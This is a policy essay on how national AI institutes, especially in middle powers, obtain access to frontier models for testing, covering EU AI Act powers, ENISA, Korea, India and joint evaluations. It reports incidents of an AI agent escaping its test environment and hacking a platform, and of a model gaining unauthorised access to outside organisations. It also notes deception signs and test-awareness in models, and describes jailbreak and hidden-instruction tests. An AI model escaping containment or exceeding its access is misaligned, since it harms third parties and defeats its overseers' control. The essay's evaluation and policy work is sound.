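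Even on the broadest reading, Article 92 does not set up routine testing before release. The AI Office has to request access to each model separately and give its reasons, and the developer can release the model without waiting for the office's approval. The office has more power after release, when it can order a company to change a model or take it off the market.

### How ENISA got Mythos 5

On 10 September the Commission announced that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. Selected partners had already been using the model for three months (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026). ENISA did not receive Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier.

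BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) attributes the EU's access to Claude Mythos 5 to Article 55 of the AI Act. This looks like a mistake, because Article 55 sets out developers' duties, such as testing their own models, and the power to demand access is in Article 92. Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" and cited no legal power, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

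Legal pressure may have played some part, because ENISA got the model less than six weeks after the AI Office's powers began. But Anthropic had promised access three months earlier, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026), and the Commission could not yet compel it then. The American export controls explain at least part of the delay. ENISA also does not enforce the Act, and OpenAI had given it GPT-6 Astra without any reported legal demand. Most likely, Anthropic kept its promise once the US government allowed it to, and the new powers gave it an extra reason not to delay further.

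In any case, ENISA joined a restricted release and did not get pre-deployment access.

### The AI Office's first demands

The AI Office first used its powers on 24 August, when it sent developers formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

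In October Virkkunen described requests covering security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to two incidents that summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found that the documents the companies voluntarily disclosed were insufficient.

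Constantin (2026) also reported, in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The exemption for testing and development is probably one difficulty, since the OpenAI agent broke out of a test. The power to ask about accidents during testing would strengthen the Commission's claim to examine unreleased models, and without it the Commission would struggle to demand a model that is still being tested.

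The requests were for information, the first step in the sequence. To go on to Article 92, the AI Office would need staff who can evaluate a frontier model. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU expand its supervisory staff for general-purpose models to at least 160 by 2030. The office can get some expertise from contractors such as METR, which has a contract to help it with methods for assessing loss of control.

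### Institutes that cannot act on their findings

Other middle powers have built institutes without giving them comparable authority. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating AI in the laws, guidance, strategies and bills of the twenty jurisdictions they studied. Only six were in binding law, and only two of those, one in the EU and one in Korea, applied to the company that built the model. The most common arrangement was self-assessment, in which an organisation checks its own model or system.

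Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only the EU's has legal power to act on its findings. UK AISI has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit. If it found a serious danger, it could warn the developer, tell ministers or publish the result, but it could not require the company to change the model. British statutes on online safety and on crime and policing contain twelve binding provisions relevant to general-purpose AI, but none places a duty on developers of general-purpose models.

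A government can apply pressure without a statute. Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI sets testing requirements for government suppliers, with checks before a system goes into use and after a major model update. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that recipients of ministry guidance take it to mean "obey". The guideline could produce useful evidence about products the government buys, but it gives Japan's institute no claim to a model that the developer has not yet put on sale.

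Outside the EU, South Korea has gone furthest. Its 2025 Framework Act on AI requires developers, among others, to assess and manage risks. A 2026 decree limits the class of powerful models covered to those that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, are state of the art and meet a test of how severe their effects could be. The EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk is lower, at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would therefore fall under the EU's stricter rules but outside the Korean class.

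It is unclear how far the Korean duty goes. In their detailed findings, Schwab and colleagues treat Article 30 of the Act as a binding duty to evaluate that applies to developers, but in their abstract they write that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes one. The Act also doesn't name catastrophic dangers such as biological weapons or loss of control, and neither it nor the decree creates a channel for reporting serious incidents. A draft notice out for consultation in mid-2026 might partly fill that gap. For access, the more important omission is a legal channel for receiving unreleased models. Korea's institute also has no enforcement powers.

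### Whether smaller markets could copy the EU

Korea could add a provision like Article 92 to its law, and other countries could follow. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would require developers to evaluate their models, but none has passed. Brazil's bill has been before its legislature for more than three years, and two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they did not expect Chile's bill to advance in its present form.

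The best argument for copying the EU is that developers would already have done most of the work, so a country that asked for the same safety measures would add little to their costs. Iradukunda, whose 2025 paper Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that the measures in the EU's Code apply to the model itself, and that making a different model for each market would cost too much. The Code would then become the worldwide standard for the companies that signed it.

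Christoph takes the opposite view about most AI rules, arguing that a company can sell the same model everywhere but give European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum, because writing the documents is cheap compared with training the model. He makes a partial exception for frontier models, where the EU may eventually require changes to the model itself.

Both arguments concern safeguards and paperwork, which can spread more easily than access. If the EU persuades a developer to strengthen a safeguard, users in Seoul may benefit automatically, but an evaluation in Brussels does not give Korean testers access to the model. Each additional institute adds to the burden that already makes developers limit access. A developer would weigh that burden against its sales in the institute's country, and could launch there months later or not at all.

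A developer that skips a market loses revenue, especially in a country as wealthy as Japan or Korea. But the country's companies would also lose a tool that their competitors have, and its banks and hospitals would still be exposed to attackers using the model from elsewhere. A government that expected this would hesitate to enforce its own law, and the developer would know that. Even the EU may hesitate, as Leicht considers its enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile.

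A foreign law cannot overrule an American export order. If the US government forbade a company to share a model and South Korea required it to, the company could pay the Korean fine or leave the Korean market, but South Korea would not get the model. Smaller countries could more realistically copy Article 91 of the EU AI Act and demand the safety documents that developers already prepare for the EU. Those documents would help a testing institute decide what to test, but it would probably still have to wait until the model's release to run the tests.

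## Whether testing without early access is worth doing

Few middle powers can count on testing a frontier model before its release. A sceptic might say that they should give up on frontier evaluation and spend the money elsewhere. The argument goes like this:

1. Evaluation can affect a release only if the evaluator has early and fairly deep access to the model.
2. Developers give that access only to governments that have a hold over them or something to offer, and a country without a frontier developer has neither.
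3. An institute in such a country therefore cannot do meaningful frontier evaluation.

Different people support different parts of this argument. Charnock and colleagues support the claim about early access, mainly because they worry that harm may come before the test. They add that a released product's safeguards can hide its abilities, and that query limits may leave too few results for sound statistics.

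The claim about leverage resembles Leicht's view. In Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, he writes that the biggest risks fall on the 193 countries with no frontier developer "to tax and regulate". According to Schwab and colleagues, he thinks these countries can do little to constrain frontier development through their own laws and should concentrate on how people use AI. This is close to the sceptical conclusion, but he is writing about regulation in general, not testing institutes.

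The conclusion follows only if "meaningful" evaluation must be able to change whether, or in what form, a developer first releases a model. Even UK AISI's work would meet that standard only when a developer chose to act on its findings, because UK AISI has no power to stop a release. If evaluation is also meaningful when it helps a hospital choose a model or a government prepare for new kinds of attack, testing a model after release can still be worth doing.

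### Testing models after release

The United States is in the position of a middle power when it wants to test Chinese models, because it cannot order a Chinese developer to provide one before release. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released it in November 2025. It was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, especially in cyber abilities and mathematics. American officials learned from the test how fast a rival was advancing, and they did not need Moonshot's help.

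Moonshot launched a successor, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together and found it well below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Testing in the eleven days between the launch and the planned release was useful because a company can still change or withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

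Still, eleven days is a long time if a model can help someone break into a power company. Safeguards also make testing harder. Trying to jailbreak a model can show how well the product resists misuse, but if the attempts fail, testers can't tell what the underlying model is able to do.

An institute can test a released model without the developer's permission only if the developer sells it to everyone, and developers have restricted access to the models with the strongest cyber abilities. Anthropic, for example, released Mythos 5.1 only to approved American organisations, so foreign institutes could not test it just by opening an account.

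### Open-weight models as stand-ins

An institute can get white-box access to open-weight models with no time limit. How much it can learn about the frontier this way depends partly on how far these models trail the best closed ones.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the closed frontier vary with the test. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found an average gap of four months in general capability since January 2026. Barry put the gap in cyber abilities at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). UK AISI measured a gap of four to five months on 70 narrow cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months in its 2025 tests.

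How far behind a model appears depends on the choice of test. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on UK AISI's cyber tasks, but CAISI put it about eight months behind on a broader set of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, may help explain such differences. It found that open models trailed by eight to ten months on tests with private questions, but by only four to six months on public ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions, which would raise a model's score more than its ability. The shortest estimates may therefore understate the lag.

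Open-weight models are worth testing even if they trail closed models by eight months. A dangerous ability that appears in a closed model this winter may appear in an open-weight model by next summer, and anyone who downloads that model can remove its safeguards. An institute that tests open-weight models is therefore studying a threat in its own right, as well as practising for tests of closed models.

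Results from testing open models carry over only partly to closed ones. If an open model can write a working exploit, stronger closed models probably can too. But a developer's training heavily affects whether a model deceives its users or behaves differently when a task looks like a test, so an institute could study Kimi for a year and learn little about whether Claude does either.

Strong open models may also become scarce. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, expect security agencies to press developers not to release open-weight models once these become dangerous enough. Open models would then fall further behind the frontier just as understanding the frontier became most important.

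### The network's joint tests

The international network of institutes has published three joint tests. After the small exercise on Llama 3.1, its members ran two larger ones in 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on a test of safeguards in ten languages. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a test of AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks.

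| | Language test, February 2025 | Agent test, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), both open-weight | A larger closed model and a smaller open-weight one |
| Languages | English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin, Telugu |
| Material | Up to 699 prompts per language on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks | 156 tasks per language on fraud and leaks of sensitive information |
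| Average share of acceptable results | 85.1% and 73.7% | About 46% and 23% |
| How often AI and human judges disagreed | Up to 18.9%, in Japanese | 15–41%, depending on the judge and language |

In the language test, Singapore's institute gave both models the prompts. Speakers of each language at the various institutes judged whether the answers were acceptable and compared their judgments with a third AI model's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of the jailbreak attempts. On privacy, safeguards were weaker in English than in other languages, which surprised the testers.

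The judges most often disagreed because an answer began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. The AI judge often accepted such answers. This finding is useful to any developer that relies on AI judges to check languages its staff don't speak.

The agent test had two parts. UK AISI led one on cybersecurity, and Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks shown in the table. Some of Singapore's tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but involved a file or web page with a hidden malicious instruction. The low pass rates partly reflect incompetence, since an agent that couldn't use the tools could also fail a harmless task. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English went wrong in execution. In at least seven English cases, an agent seemed to realise that its surroundings were simulated.

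None of this was frontier evaluation. Both models in the language test were small, and each exercise reported a single run per language and model. The institutes said they cared more about methods than results. They gained practice, but some gained more than others. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) went through the published records to see who had done what. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Australia ran its own tests in both of the larger exercises, and France, Korea and the EU's AI Office did so in the agent test. Korea, for example, compared open-weight models of different sizes and found that larger ones generally passed more often.

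Kenya and Canada have no documented test runs of their own in any exercise. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent test, including phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them. Adan and colleagues can't tell whether Kenya and Canada chose this role. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of a test. They also found no joint exercise published since the agent test, so the network hasn't yet shown that it can keep up with newer models.

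### What a middle power could offer

The joint tests suggest that a middle power could trade knowledge of its languages and industries for early access. A developer that wants to sell to Japanese banks has good reason to learn where its safeguards fail in Japanese. Chatham House advises governments to seek partnerships that exchange specialised capabilities for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models.

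But a developer can often get this knowledge without giving early access in return. Singapore put the data from the language test online, where any company can use it, and a company can also hire its own Japanese speakers. An institute would have more bargaining power if it kept some of its tests private, but then it would contribute less to the network.

Natural resources are harder to replace. A commentary from Australia's Lowy Institute suggests that the country use its minerals and renewable energy to gain a foothold in the AI industry. But a government that threatened to withhold minerals to get a few weeks of model testing would risk a large trade for a small concession, and American officials would probably not believe the threat.

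A government could also buy access. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht proposes long-term agreements between governments and developers to secure supplies of frontier AI. He identifies three risks. The developer might raise its prices, so a country should stay able to switch suppliers. It might ration computing power, so the country should use data centres in several places. Or the exporter might cut the country off altogether. A secure domestic data centre and a weaker model from a trusted ally would reduce the harm, but he concedes that nobody can avoid this last risk entirely.

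Leicht's agreements are about using AI, not testing it. But a government buying AI for its whole civil service could reasonably ask for four weeks with each new model before release. The main objection is that such a contract would not bind the US government, as the June export order showed. Leicht also admits that middle powers don't have enough leverage to get good terms, and recommends that they negotiate together.

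Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) makes a similar case for bargaining as a bloc. Developers want governments to trust their products, and both want to prevent a cyber crisis. Middle powers could coordinate through the institutes' network, although its members did not design it for political action. They would also have to stop undercutting one another; so far each has been signing its own memorandum.

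### A jointly owned developer

More radically, middle powers could build a frontier model together. Abecassis and colleagues propose pooling computing power, researchers and data, much as European countries pooled resources for the aircraft maker Airbus. They point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

Computing power is the weak point. By their figures, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 advanced H100 chips in October 2025, while the other G7 countries together had 79,000. They projected that by 2028 a leading training run would cost $6.6 billion and its computing cluster $20.6 billion.

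Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey defend the idea in *Access is Not Safety*, a paper for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. They argue that access to someone else's model can be revoked and gives no say in how the developer trains it. Their example is Mythos 5, in which UK AISI saw clearer signs of autonomy and deception than it had seen before. They concede that Europe has about a tenth of America's working AI computing power. Newer methods for spreading one training run across several countries would help Europe combine its computing power, but nobody has yet shown that they work for the largest models.

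Leicht has moved towards this idea. *Import Imperatives* called it exceedingly unlikely that middle powers would develop frontier systems. In an interview recorded a week after the June export order, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he set out a range of strategies and admitted that several probably wouldn't happen. One was for allied democracies to build their own frontier models, which his interviewer, Reed, says would cost about $500 billion over four years. Abecassis and colleagues had written of tens of billions for infrastructure, so supporters of the plan don't agree even roughly on its price.

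A more basic objection for testing is that the partners could inspect their own model as deeply as they liked and still have no access to the next one from OpenAI or Anthropic. Having their own model might help them bargain for that access, since they would then have an unreleased frontier model to offer in exchange.

### India's experience

India has debated these choices since 2024 and had to make some of them in a hurry in 2026. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024), from the think tank Carnegie India, argued that India should set up its own institute to build expertise in testing, stay involved in international discussions and perhaps reduce the need for burdensome regulation.

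Three months later, *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (Chaudhuri, 2024) described the debate over an Indian institute. Supporters thought it could speak for poorer countries and supply testing skills the government lacked. Sceptics feared another bureaucracy, created because the West wanted one. Chaudhuri, then Carnegie India's director, suggested an institute unlike the existing ones, with laboratories for uses such as farming, water and health, cheap computing power, and open models adapted with Indian data. Neither essay explained how India would obtain an unreleased American model. This hardly mattered for Chaudhuri's version, because it could work with models that anyone can download.

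By May 2026, Mythos Preview had made access urgent. In *Securing Access to Frontier AI*, Chaudhuri (2026) proposed a "Trusted AI Corridor", a set of agreed protocols under which American companies could legally share their best models with Indian users and officials. He argued that India needed this more than Japan or Britain did because it is not a treaty ally of the United States and has struggled to get other controlled technology, such as jet engines. But India had a large market to bargain with. Microsoft and Google had invested more than $30 billion there in eight months, and India could make business harder for companies that withheld their best models.

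The June export order was a bad sign for this plan. India lost access even though it was Anthropic's second-largest market by industry estimates, according to *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026). Treaty allies lost access too, so the status Chaudhuri wanted India to match offered little protection. A corridor might still have gotten India a warning or restored its access sooner, but the US government could close it whenever it saw a security risk.

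S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, said that India still wanted access to Mythos but could not wait for it. The ministry had begun checking critical software with other models that were "around 60-70% as capable as Mythos". He did not say how the ministry had measured this. Like the Japanese banks, the ministry was using the models for defence, not evaluating them. That makes sense, because a weaker model that finds most of the flaws today is more useful to a bank than a better model it can't use.

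ORF Middle East, a think tank, argues that middle powers should plan ways out of dependence rather than hope that Washington selects them for access. Gupta reports that Indian companies were already considering Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and Qwen. An Indian institute could usefully test those models for hidden weaknesses and for how they behave in Indian languages, and it would need no foreign permission. In the agent test, Hindi and Telugu were among the languages in which AI judges were least reliable, and no Indian institute took part to check the judges' work.

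### Britain's case for a second line of work

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, think even UK AISI should rely less on testing before release. It regained access after 17 days, but they argue that it can no longer take access for granted. They want it to help build a British industry of companies that test AI systems. UK AISI already publishes Inspect, a free testing tool that several other national institutes use, and it could help set the standards that testing companies must meet to work on critical infrastructure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want it to do more research on how to verify claims about AI systems and trace what AI agents do.

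None of this depends on the White House, and Japan or Canada could do much of it too. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that ministers would have to widen the institute's mandate for it to take on the industry role, and that it must not spread its technical staff too thinly. Those staff may also be harder to keep if the work moves away from the newest models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute's pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, so Britain would be unwise to give up that work while it still has access, but it can build the rest now, before the next interruption.
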